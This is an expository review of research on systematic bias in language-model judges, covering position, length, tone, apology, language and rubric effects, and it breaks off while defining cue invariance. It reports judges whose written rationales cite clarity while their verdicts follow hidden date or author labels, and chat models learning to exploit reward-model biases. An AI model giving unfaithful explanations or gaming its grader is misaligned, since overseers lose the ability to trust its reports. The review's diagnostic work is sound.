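# Systematic Bias in Language-Model Judges: What Is Known About Its Causes and How to Find and Correct It

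## What a judge model is and what counts as a systematic error

A judge model is a language model that scores, ranks or labels the outputs of other models or of people. Developers turned to judges for open-ended tasks because human graders are slow and expensive, and older metrics such as BLEU compare a text with a reference answer, which helps little when many answers are acceptable. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the paper from which the practice spread, argued that judges can grade at scale and explain their grades. It also reported that most of the judges it tested favoured the answer in first position, that padding could raise an answer's standing, and that judges might favour their own writing. Researchers have since found many more errors but know far less about the causes. Vasava and Jiang write in *Beyond Scores* (2026) that how a judge arrives at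 a rating "remains poorly understood".

### From prompt to verdict

A judge model receives a prompt containing the question, one or more answers, and usually some criteria. In pointwise judging, the prompt contains one answer and the model gives it a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a typical example. The prompt marks where the answer begins and ends, and tells the model to put faithful execution of the instruction ahead of helpfulness and level of detail, to avoid bias, and to reply with only a whole number from 0 to 9.

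In pairwise judging, the judge compares two answers and chooses between them. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, showed five judges a request and two responses without naming the systems that wrote them, and asked for a short justification followed by A, B or tie. They ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses, and recorded a win only if both runs picked the same system. In some set-ups, the judge ranks a longer list of answers. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, treat all these set-ups as one function that takes the samples and a context of instructions, criteria and worked examples as inputs.

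The printed verdict is only a small part of what the model computes. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software around it then picks one. When the next token is due to be a rating from 1 to 5, a researcher can read off the probabilities of those five tokens, rescale them so that they sum to one, and compute the expected rating:

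expected rating = Σ r · P(r)

Suppose a judge puts probability 0.5 on a rating of 4 for each of two summaries. It puts the rest on 5 (0.4) and 3 (0.1) for the first summary, and on 3 (0.4) and 2 (0.1) for the second. The judge prints "4" both times, but the expected ratings are 4.3 and 3.4. In tests across four models and two datasets, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the expected rating agreed with human preferences more often than the most likely token in 92 of 120 cases, partly because printed scores often tie. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) similarly uses the token probabilities, dividing the probability of the "yes" tokens by the combined probability of the "yes" and "no" tokens.

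The expected rating is more sensitive to bias than the printed one. A cue that lowers the expected rating from 4.3 to 3.9 can leave the printed rating at 4. But a commercial interface may expose only the 20 most likely tokens, and a judge that writes an explanation first tends to put most of its probability on one rating. In pointwise scoring with GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found that the average spread of the ratings, on a 0-to-1 scale, fell from 0.103 to 0.039 when the model wrote an explanation first.

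### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a general-purpose chat model with a grading prompt. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use judges of this kind to compare models (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, *Reliability without Validity*, 2026).

A fine-tuned judge is a general model that its developers have trained further on examples of grading. Prometheus 2 is a well-known one. Its official template, which *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reproduces, supplies an instruction, a response, a reference answer worth 5 points and a rubric for one criterion, and the model writes feedback before its score. Because the template covers only one criterion, *AgentJudgeBench* had to call the model four times per record to grade four. Fine-tuned judges are used for routine grading, such as scoring summaries, and increasingly for labelling preference data.

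Developers make a reward model by replacing the part of a language model that predicts words with one that outputs a single number instead of text. They train it on preference data (pairs of answers, with a label for the one that people or another model preferred) so that the preferred answer gets the higher number. Reward models are mainly used to train chat models. The reward model scores the chat model's answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the chat model can learn to exploit a bias in the reward model. Because a reward model typically scores each answer separately, it cannot favour the first of two answers, though it can favour the longer one. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls reward models "discriminative judges" and judges that write text "generative judges".

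Judges also work on data before any training starts, where they label samples, filter out poor ones and check annotations.

A new kind of judge, the typed decision model, appeared in 2026. It returns a probability for each permitted option in a single pass and writes no text. The company TypeSafe introduced the category with a model named Jev, and *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that a public catalogue already offers dozens of such models. Most are fine-tuned language models, so they may well inherit the biases of ordinary language-model judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight of them with an instruction to ignore the order of the answers, and all eight changed verdicts when the order was swapped. They were also 37 times cheaper than the 2026 language-model judges in the same study, so people will probably use them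 widely despite this bias.

### Bias, noise and capability error

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, give a formal definition of bias that follows the convention of the field. Let x be the complete prompt, s(x) the score, and T a change that leaves the factual content and logic of the answer intact. An unbiased judge satisfies

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

where E stands for an average, in practice over many prompts. One such change writes "GPT-4:" in front of an answer. Another appends a note that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful. If the average score moves by more than chance allows, the judge has a bias with respect to that cue.

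The definition only works if T leaves the answer's quality unchanged. There is little doubt about this with a prefix, because the answer itself stays identical. It is harder to be sure with a rewrite that makes the prose longer or more emotional, and Xu and colleagues had people confirm that their rewrites preserved rated quality. Whether a cue is irrelevant also depends on the task. The 0-to-9 prompt described above tells the judge to mark down answers that contain more than the instruction asks for, so some preference for brevity is correct under that prompt. Finally, a judge can react to a cue without its average score changing. If a fake citation raises half of all scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point, the judge still satisfies the equation.

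Lukassen and colleagues avoid this last problem by counting changed verdicts in either direction, so they must account for noise, which is variation without a consistent direction. Much of it comes from the random choice of tokens. Earlier studies summarised by Norman and colleagues found that judges repeat their verdict more than 95% of the time when the temperature, which controls randomness, is 0, and as little as 70% of the time when it is 1. Lukassen and colleagues therefore send each unaltered prompt twice. If a cue changes 12% of verdicts and repetition alone changes 5%, only the "excess" of 7 percentage points counts towards bias.

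A judge can be consistent across repeated runs and still be badly biased. A judge that always picks the first answer, for example, is perfectly consistent but has the largest possible position bias. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose agreement with themselves on repeated runs was at least 0.95. Yet when each pair of answers was shown in both orders, the share of wins for one position was 19.2 and 12.5 percentage points away from an even split.

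Capability error is different from bias. Zhou and colleagues treat the verdict as a function of three inputs: the task-related quality of the answers, their irrelevant attributes, and the surrounding context. Bias is a systematic change in the verdict when the attributes or the context vary and quality stays fixed. A capability error is a misjudgment of quality itself, caused by a lack of knowledge or reasoning skill. In one of their examples, a response says the square root of 36 is 7 because 7 times 7 is 36. A judge that prefers this response has missed the multiplication error, which can happen without any irrelevant cue.

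Zhou and colleagues object that earlier work classified such failures as bias. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), which introduced the widely used CALM bias tests, includes "fallacy oversight", and the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) also lists it as a bias. The objection seems right. When Lukassen and colleagues later reran CALM, the fallacy test was the only one of their tests in which a good judge should change its verdict, because the change breaks the reasoning of the better answer. The distinction also matters in practice, because swapping the order of answers or hiding a label does not help a judge that cannot multiply.

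To measure the two separately, Zhou and colleagues take only the verdicts that were correct before they added the cue and compute the share that become wrong once it is added. Two reward models, both 83% accurate, scored 23.3% and 11.4%. The separation is imperfect because a weak judge's correct verdict may have been a guess, and guesses flip easily with or without a cue.

Bias and lack of capability often occur together. Across eight judges on one dataset, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and how often verdicts flip when the answers are reordered, although the stronger judges kept some bias. Lukassen and colleagues found that most cues mainly flipped verdicts that the typed decision models were unsure about. Plausibly, cues determine the verdict when the judge cannot tell which answer is better. Such a verdict results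 from both the cue and the judge's limited capability, but it counts as bias under the definition because removing the cue would have changed it.

### How a more accurate judge can give a worse result

People usually combine a judge's verdicts into a win rate, where the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. For example, suppose two equally good systems, one long-winded and one terse, are compared 1,000 times, so each should win 500.

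The first judge errs at random in 20% of cases. The long-winded system keeps about 400 of the 500 wins it deserved and gains about 100 it did not, so its win rate is still 50%, which is correct. The second judge never errs against the long-winded system, but gives it 100 of the 500 comparisons it should have lost. This judge is right in 900 of 1,000 comparisons, yet it produces a win rate of 60%. The more accurate judge therefore shows a clear winner between two equally good systems, because all of its errors favor the same one.

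More data makes only the first judge's win rate more accurate. The standard deviation of that win rate due to chance is about 1.3 percentage points at 1,000 comparisons and about 0.13 points at 100,000. The second judge's win rate stays at 60% however many comparisons are made.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) supplies the terms for the general case, which carry over from grading single answers to this example. Let θ be the true win rate of the long-winded system, q₁ the probability that the judge recognises a deserved win, and q₀ the probability that it recognises a deserved loss. The reported win rate is then

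θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)·(1 − q₀)

For the random judge, q₁ and q₀ are both 0.8. If the true win rate were 70%, the reported rate would be 62%, which is too low but still identifies the better system. For the biased judge, q₁ is 1 and q₀ is 0.8, so the reported rate exceeds 50% whenever θ exceeds 37.5%. If the long-winded system were better in only 40% of comparisons, its reported win rate would be 52%.

Gera, Boni and colleagues argue in *JuStRank* (2025) that scoring a judge one verdict at a time misses this because it ignores which system wrote which answer. Han and Kim's results suggest how large the problem is with current judges. Their five judges regraded 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. Han and Kim then looked at 23 pairs of systems for which the votes showed a clear preference. Two small judges named the voters' favourite in 22 of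 the 23. GPT-6 Luna reached a statistically significant result on 14 pairs and agreed with the voters on seven. Votes are an imperfect measure of quality, so some of that gap may reflect the voters' tastes rather than the judge's errors.

Using a panel of judges is a common remedy, but *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) points out that averaging and juries assume that the judges' errors cancel out. These errors often do not cancel out. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. In up to 28% of its comparisons, one system looked significantly better only when the analysis ignored those shared errors.

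Capability errors can also skew a win rate. If a judge cannot follow algebra, the system that makes more algebra mistakes repeatedly benefits. A lopsided win rate is therefore a reason to look for bias, but proving it requires changing the suspected cue and checking whether the judge's verdicts change.

### Where to look for a cause

Changing a cue can show that it affects the verdict, but not why. Researchers can look for the reason in the rationale the judge writes, its training data, or its internal computation. Rationales are the easiest evidence to obtain, but the stated reason may not be what produced the verdict. Training data can show whether, say, human labellers already preferred long answers, but only if the developer has published it. Researchers can examine internal computation only in models whose weights are public. Xu and colleagues tested the behaviour of seven judges but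 analysed the internal computation of only three, which had 8 to 14 billion parameters each. It is uncertain how far such findings apply to the largest commercial judges.

Work on the inside of a judge needs a few terms. Current language models are almost all transformers. A transformer converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that runs through the stack at a given token is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice, first the output of its attention heads and then the output of its MLP:

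new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

An attention head moves information between tokens. For the current token, it computes a weight for each earlier token and adds information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. This is how the content of an answer can reach the end of the prompt, where the judge produces its rating. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. The two fine-tuned judges that Vasava and Jiang examined, Themis and Prometheus, each have 32 layers with 32 heads per layer, or 1,024 heads per model.

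The vectors computed along the way are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into one number for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities, including the P(r) used to calculate the expected rating. If a judge sees the same answer with and without a flattering label, each layer produces two activations at the final token, one for each version. Subtracting the activation without the label from the one with it gives a vector that represents what the label changed at that layer.

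## What tests from the outside can and cannot show

Most of the evidence on biased judges comes from perturbation tests, in which a researcher changes one cue, holds the quality of the answers fixed and measures how much the verdicts change. The method requires only prompts and verdicts, so it works on any judge, including commercial ones whose weights are secret.

### How a perturbation test works

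A perturbation test starts with a cue that should not affect the judge's verdict. JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, covers twelve such cues, including length, citations, attractive formatting, confident wording, emotional tone, the order of the answers and a claim that most people prefer one of them. The test can only find a bias that somebody thought to look for, although automated searches now look for others.

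Next, the researcher needs matched prompts that differ only in the cue. For cues of writing style, Zhou and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had compared and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both, removing the cue from the better answer and adding it to the worse one. For other cues, a template is enough. To test the effect of a claimed majority, for instance, researchers add the claim that 90% of people prefer answer B.

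If a test puts a cue only on the worse answer, a judge that dislikes the cue will look robust, or even more accurate. Lukassen and colleagues therefore tested fake citations on each answer separately. The median typed decision model picked the better answer 66% of the time without a citation, 81% when the worse answer had one, and 41% when the better answer had one.

The researcher then has to check that the change did not affect quality. Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare most of the altered pairs again and kept a pair only if the model agreed with the original human preference. Of 500 pairs per cue, they kept 291 for length and 380 for citations. But because Gemini is itself a judge, this check probably removes some of the pairs in which the cue has the strongest effect, so the benchmark may understate biases that other judges share with Gemini. Researchers can also damage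 a good answer, so that they know the correct verdict in advance. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) appends repeated sentences to a reference answer, which makes it longer and worse. This method needs no checker but only works for fairly crude changes.

Some tests also need a control. Lukassen and colleagues added notes such as one saying that the assistant behind an answer was a refugee. These notes changed about 3 verdicts in 100 more than repetition alone would. A control note calling the assistant a software engineer changed about 4. Without that control, the result could have been mistaken for a small prejudice against certain groups, but the judges were apparently reacting to the presence of any note.

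In pairwise judging, the researcher shows every pair in both orders, because otherwise a preference for whichever option comes first can look like a preference for the cue. Lukassen and colleagues measure the shift as how much more often verdicts change when the prompt is altered than when the original is repeated. If the cue has no effect, the altered prompt is just another copy of the original, and it shouldn't matter which of the judge's replies counts as the repetition. To test whether the excess could be due to chance, they therefore reassign that role at random 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled data give an excess as large as the real one. They also resample the test items 10,000 times to get a 95% interval, and they report a bias only if the whole interval lies above 5 verdicts in 100. This rule can miss a bias in a noisy judge. Solar Decide changed about one in ten verdicts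 when it received the same preference question again, and its intervals were so wide that seven of its twelve tests were inconclusive.

The direction of the changes also matters, because some changes correct errors. Zhou and colleagues' cues made 288 correct verdicts of the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B wrong and 243 wrong verdicts correct, so its accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 correct verdicts and gained 118. The gains may come from judges penalizing certain cues, or from other changes that the rewriting accidentally introduced.

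### Position, length and tone

Studies from 2023 and 2024 named position, verbosity and self-enhancement bias, but developers have since replaced most of the judges those studies tested. More recently, *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had twelve judges compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges gave separate verdicts on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and human annotators compared the same pairs on the same criteria.

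To measure position bias, Mikhailov and colleagues count a verdict for the first answer as +1, a verdict for the second as −1 and a tie as 0, then average over both orders. A judge with no position preference scores 0. The twelve judges averaged +0.14. The small Qwen2.5-7B scored +0.48, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.00 and GPT-5 leaned slightly towards the second answer, at −0.07. A judge can score near zero and still change many of its verdicts when the answers are swapped. Qwen3-32B scored −0.01 but kept only 68% of its verdicts, because its changes in the two directions roughly cancelled out.

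The bias was strongest for relevance (+0.20) and weakest for naturalness (+0.06). It was also stronger in English, Norwegian and Spanish (about +0.20) than in Hindi, Yoruba and French (+0.07 to +0.09). The difference between criteria is more trustworthy than the difference between languages, because the judges assessed the same pairs on all five criteria, whereas the test material varied between languages. The English part contains 105 additional instructions, including all the summarisation tasks, and uses answers from older models.

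Position bias has nearly disappeared from the newest general-purpose judges. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, the excess was at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five language models from 2026, compared with 37 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. The bias has returned in typed decision models, where the excess reaches 24 in 100.

The evidence on length is harder to interpret. Ten of the twelve judges tested by Mikhailov and colleagues chose the longer answer more often than the human annotators did. On average, judges chose it 64.9% of the time and annotators 60.2%. For overall quality, there was no gap when the two answers had similar lengths, but it grew to 9.1 percentage points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Among the criteria, the gap was largest for naturalness (6.5 points) and smallest for relevance (1.4). It reached 7.5 to 8.9 points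 in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, but in Hindi and Yoruba the judges chose the longer answer slightly less often than the annotators did. Those two exceptions nearly disappear when the three judges that often failed to give a usable verdict are excluded.

Yet when Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, all five of the 2026 language-model judges favoured it less. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found almost no effect in either direction from rewording answers at greater length without changing their meaning. These results are compatible because "length" means something different in each. Long answers from real models often contain more information, whereas padding adds nothing useful, and current judges seem able to detect that. A judge can therefore favour long answers in everyday use and still show no preference for padded ones in a test.

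Tone now has a larger effect than position or length. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs in which both answers reached the correct result but one was clearer. Rewriting the clearer answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%. The tone change affected the 2026 language-model judges about as strongly.

### Apologies and English answers

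Some cues matter only in a particular field. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant studied judges that decide which of two answers is safer, and suspected that an apology would sway them, since models usually apologise when they refuse a harmful request. They added an apology to the start of an answer and left the rest unchanged, including any harmful content. In one test, the judge compared an answer with a copy that had an apology added, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the copy with the apology almost every time, for a net win rate of 97%. In another test, closer to normal use, they added apologies to all the answers of one of two competing models, which raised that model's win rate by 15 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

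The gap between 97 and 15 comes from the design of the tests. When two answers are otherwise identical, the apology is the only difference a judge can base its choice on, whereas two different answers usually give it better reasons to choose. Answer order, by contrast, mattered more when the answers differed. Most judges called near-identical answers a tie in either order, but with different answers the order shifted win rates by up to 29 points. The eleven judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers may not hold for current ones. The judges also disagreed about apologies, and Command R marked apologetic answers down.

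Judges also use language as a cue when two answers are in different languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on multiple-choice questions that translators had put into 14 languages. Each judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language. A judge that ignores language should be equally accurate whichever language the correct answer is in. With English questions, most judges were more accurate when the correct answer was in English, which means they chose English answers partly because of the language. When the question was in the other language, the results varied by judge. Aya-Expanse-32B still favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B favoured the language of the question.

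### Verdicts that follow the rubric

The grading instructions can influence verdicts too. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, worked mainly with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians. Given a conversation, an answer and one criterion, the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, classified the answer as meeting the criterion or not. Bagaria and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict these verdicts from the criterion's text alone.

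One of the two verdicts is much more common, so a classifier that always guessed it would be right 78 to 89% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on the two verdicts, would be only 50%. The actual classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 80 to 88% without seeing any answers.

Some criteria are hard to meet, and even a perfect judge would fail most answers on them. A classifier could therefore partly predict a perfect judge's verdicts too, so this result alone does not show that the judge is faulty. Bagaria and colleagues ran two further experiments to address this. In the first, another model wrote one answer that met a criterion and one that violated it. The judge passed only the answer that met the criterion in just 186 of 493 cases, gave both answers the same verdict in 219, and passed only the one that violated it in 88. In the second, they kept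 the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases with answers from Gemma and 32.2% with answers from Llama.

Some of these failures may come from the test rather than the judge. In 82% of the Gemma cases, the judge ruled that the answer met neither the original criterion nor its reversal, which can be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions a dose gives neither the right dose nor a wrong one. The 88 backward verdicts look more like capability errors than a reaction to an irrelevant cue, and the judge had only 7 billion parameters. We don't yet know whether large judges ignore answers to the same extent.

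### Why the tests do not identify a cause

In ordinary data, cues such as length and apologies are correlated with quality. Some of the long answers that Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators preferred were presumably better because they covered more. Safe answers often contain an apology because they refuse a harmful request. If most of the safe answers in a dataset begin with an apology, a judge that detects only apologies will agree with human graders about as often as one that detects harm.

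Editing the text breaks this link but can introduce new differences. An emotional rewrite may also make an answer less clear, and clarity was what separated the better answers from the worse ones in Lukassen and colleagues' tone test. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which suggests that certain rewrites altered more than the tone. Similarly, judges often mark an answer down for fake citations, but some of the invented sources are implausible, and a careful human reader might mark it down too.

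Judges are usually compared with human labels, which may contain the same biases. Excluding ties, Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators preferred the answer labelled A in 58 to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. Either the annotators favoured A or the better answers were labelled A more often. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so the labels can't be checked against a second annotator's. For length, the judges exceeded the human rate by 4.7 points. If part of the human preference is a bias, the judges' true bias is larger than that.

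Several mechanisms could usually explain even a clean result. For example, a judge might prefer English answers because English text is more predictable to it. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. Zhou, Luo and colleagues found only a modest correlation, about −0.3 to −0.4, between perplexity and preference in M-Prometheus-14B. Even at the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Predictability can therefore explain part of the language bias, but not all. Researchers have a similar dispute about self-preference.

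Comparing related models can narrow the possibilities. Two typed decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are modified versions of Qwen3.8-27B. A claimed majority changed 6 in 100 of Qwen's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26 and 27 in 100 for the modified models. The conversion evidently added to the bias. But it involved new training, changed the request format, removed the written explanation and changed how the verdict was read out, all at once. Lukassen and colleagues cannot tell which of these changes was responsible.

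### Separating correlated cues with regression

Some cues are difficult to edit one at a time. An answer with more citations, for example, is usually longer and may contain more facts. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) separated such cues statistically in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, in which researchers had chosen between two cited answers to a scientific question, and had four language-model judges compare the same answers in both orders.

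Their method is mixed-effects regression. In simplified form, the model is

log-odds(A preferred) = b₀ + b₁·Δdiversity + b₂·Δcount + b₃·Δage + b₄·Δlength + b₅·Δcontent + group effects

The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the judge prefers answer A. Each Δ is the value for answer A minus the value for answer B, in standard deviations. The coefficient b₂ therefore measures how the log-odds change when answer A has more citations than B but the two are alike in the other measured respects. The group effects adjust for the models that wrote the answers and for the subject and type of question. Without them, the judge could appear to favor citations only because a strong model uses many.

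Hou and colleagues measure the diversity of citations by their entropy,

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has an entropy of 2. An answer with eight citations, five of them to one paper and one to each of three others, has an entropy of about 1.55. It has twice as many citations but less diversity, and cases like this allow the regression to separate the two.

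One standard deviation more diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with human readers and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the judges. But more citations lowered that chance by 3.5 points with human readers and by 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic-70B, while two other judges showed no clear effect. The three general-purpose judges preferred longer answers, but Skywork, the only one specially trained for judging, did not.

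But a regression can control only for variables that have been measured. Hou and colleagues did not measure accuracy or clarity, and their measure of content captures only how much of one answer has no counterpart in the other. If more accurate answers tend to have more diverse citations, the estimated effect of citation diversity will include part of the effect of accuracy. The results also differ between datasets. Human readers strongly preferred longer answers, by 21.4 points, in ResearchQA, a smaller dataset with 169 comparisons, but showed no clear preference in SciArena. Hou and colleagues present all these numbers as correlations.

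They also edited the reference lists in ResearchQA directly. Shuffling the words in the titles or replacing the years with wrong ones lowered the preference for an answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points, so the references themselves do affect the judges' preferences. Wrong years from the past lowered the preference more than years in the future, even though a reference from the future is impossible. This is hard to explain if the judges check whether an answer's sources are plausible.

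### When 87% of reviewers dislike an answer

Suppose a prompt contains an answer and a note saying that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. The note doesn't change the answer, so any drop in the average score is a bias under the formal definition. But someone who trusted the reviewers would have good reason to think less of the answer.

Whether the note is evidence of the answer's quality depends on how it got there. Suppose that an answer is initially as likely to be good as poor, and that notes like this accompany 60% of poor answers and 20% of good ones. The note should then lower the probability that the answer is good from 50% to 25%. If somebody attaches the notes at random, they accompany good and poor answers equally often, and the probability should stay at 50%.

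In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, the claimed majority always supports the worse answer, so following it is always a mistake. But the judge cannot tell this from the prompt. Lukassen and colleagues told the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants, but not other people's opinions. Every typed decision model also reacted more to a majority of 90% than to one of 60%, which is consistent with either following the crowd or weighing evidence sensibly.

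In most cases, the purpose of the verdict should determine whether it is a bias for a judge to lower a score because of reviews. It is a bias in a benchmark, which needs the judge's own assessment of an answer. If the judge repeats the reviewers' opinion, anyone who later combines its verdict with theirs counts that opinion twice. The prompt should therefore include an instruction to disregard reviews. If the task is to predict which answers users will like, genuine reviews are relevant and the judge should consider them.

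Better tests could also separate the two kinds of judge. Researchers could state in the prompt that a program attached the note at random, or they could attach the note to a simple sum that the judge can check. In both cases, a judge that uses evidence well should give the same score with the note as without it.

### What closed judges allow

Outsiders can run only tests of this kind on most commercial judges, because the companies publish neither the training data nor the weights. Without the weights, outsiders cannot use, for example, the methods of the recent study of seven biases in activation space.

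Tests from the outside are less controlled than they look. Users cannot set the temperature of three of the seven language-model judges that Lukassen and colleagues used, and two always reason in hidden text before they answer. Even at a temperature of 0, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated their comparisons. To learn why a closed judge preferred an answer, researchers can do little more than ask it for an explanation.

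## Why a judge's stated reasons do not reveal its errors

A rationale is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the verdict. Suppose a judge prefers an essay because a label says an expert wrote it. The rationale "this essay comes from an expert" is faithful, even if the label should not have mattered. The rationale "this essay is clearer" is unfaithful, even if the essay is clearer and a reader would find the reason convincing. If judges wrote faithful rationales, anyone could find a judge's biases by reading its rationales, even if the judge were a closed commercial model.

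### Counting shifts and mentions

Researchers test whether a judge's stated reasons are faithful by attaching labels to two answers and then swapping the labels. They measure how often the swap changes the judge's choice (the verdict shift rate, or VSR) and what share of its rationales mention the label (the cue acknowledgment rate, or CAR).

In an invented example, a judge compares 100 pairs of answers twice, with the labels swapped in the second run. In the first run, answer 1 is labeled "new" and answer 2 "old", and the judge picks answer 1 in 60 pairs. In the second run, the judge switches from answer 1 to answer 2 in 26 pairs, following the "new" label, and from answer 2 to answer 1 in 6 pairs. The verdict changes in 32 of the 100 pairs, so the VSR is 32%. The judge writes 200 rationales across the two runs, and if 10 of them mention the labels, the CAR is 5%.

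Published figures are usually lower than this VSR, because researchers often report the net shift instead. Here the judge picked answer 1 in 60 pairs before the swap and in 40 after it, a net shift of 20 points. The 6 changes against the label cancel out 6 of the 26 that followed it.

The labels don't decide every verdict, so a faithful judge could have a CAR below 100%. But if the judge has no random variation, then in each of the 32 pairs where the verdict changed, one of the two verdicts must differ from the one it would have given without labels. A faithful judge would therefore mention the labels in at least 32 of its 200 rationales, for a CAR of at least 16%.

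### Labels that judges follow but rarely mention

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. They added a sentence about each text below the pair, for example that a human expert wrote it or that it dates from 1950. The judge had to return its choice and "a brief explanation".

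When labels dated the first ELI5 answer to 2025 and the second to 1950, GPT-4o picked the first in 72 of 100 pairs. When the dates were swapped, it picked the first in only 42, a net shift of 30 points. The same swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 points on the LitBench stories, and Gemini's by 16 and 4 points on the two datasets. Author labels also shifted choices, by 18 points for GPT-4o on ELI5 when "expert" and "unknown source" were swapped, and by 22 points for Gemini on LitBench when "human" and "language model" were swapped.

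The CAR was exactly zero for both judges, on both datasets and for every label. The judges instead cited clarity, fluency or completeness as the reasons for their choices.

Some of the smaller shifts may be due to chance. With 100 pairs, a net shift of 4 points is weak evidence even if only four verdicts changed, because four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The 30-point shift is far too large to be due to chance. Whether a judge should consider the date of a factual explanation doesn't affect whether its stated reasons are faithful. The date may be relevant, since a text from 1950 may be outdated, but a judge that relied on it for that reason should have had no trouble saying so.

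*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study, tested six judges on the same two datasets and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows its results for the dates and for "educated" against "uneducated" authors on the LitBench stories. Shifts are net, in percentage points, and mentions are the share of rationales that refer to the label.

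| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentions | Education: shift | Education: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Two judges with public weights mentioned the date and the author's education much more often on the factual questions of ELI5. Gemma 3 mentioned the date in 46% of its rationales and education in 58%, while Qwen3 mentioned them in 57% and 76%. The other four judges never mentioned the date and mentioned education in at most 7%. Gemma and Qwen3 may treat a recent date or an educated author as an acceptable reason to trust a factual answer but not to prefer a story. The date still influenced both judges even though they often mentioned it. Swapping the dates shifted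 Gemma's judgments by 37 points and Qwen3's by 32.

A judge's mention of a cue does not prove that the cue affected its verdict. On ELI5, Gemma mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its rationales and Qwen3 in 46%, yet the net shifts in their verdicts were 0 and −3 points. The label may have had no effect, or it may have helped some answers and harmed as many others, which would not appear in a net shift. Swapping the gender labels hardly changed any judge's verdicts, and no judge mentioned those labels.

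The six judges are from 2025 or earlier. Several GPT-4o figures are the same in both papers, so the second paper is probably not an independent replication for that judge.

### Cue invariance

A researcher can count mentions of a date but will find it harder to count mentions of, say, a confident tone. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, therefore use a broader test, which is whether the verdict and the rationale stay the same when only the cues change. Let X be the texts under comparison, C the cues, r the ranking and e the rationale. A judge is cue-invariant if

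Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

where φ is some measurable property of the rationale, such as its similarity to another text. Tapwal and colleagues call a violation of the first equation outcome anchoring and a violation of the second rationale anchoring.

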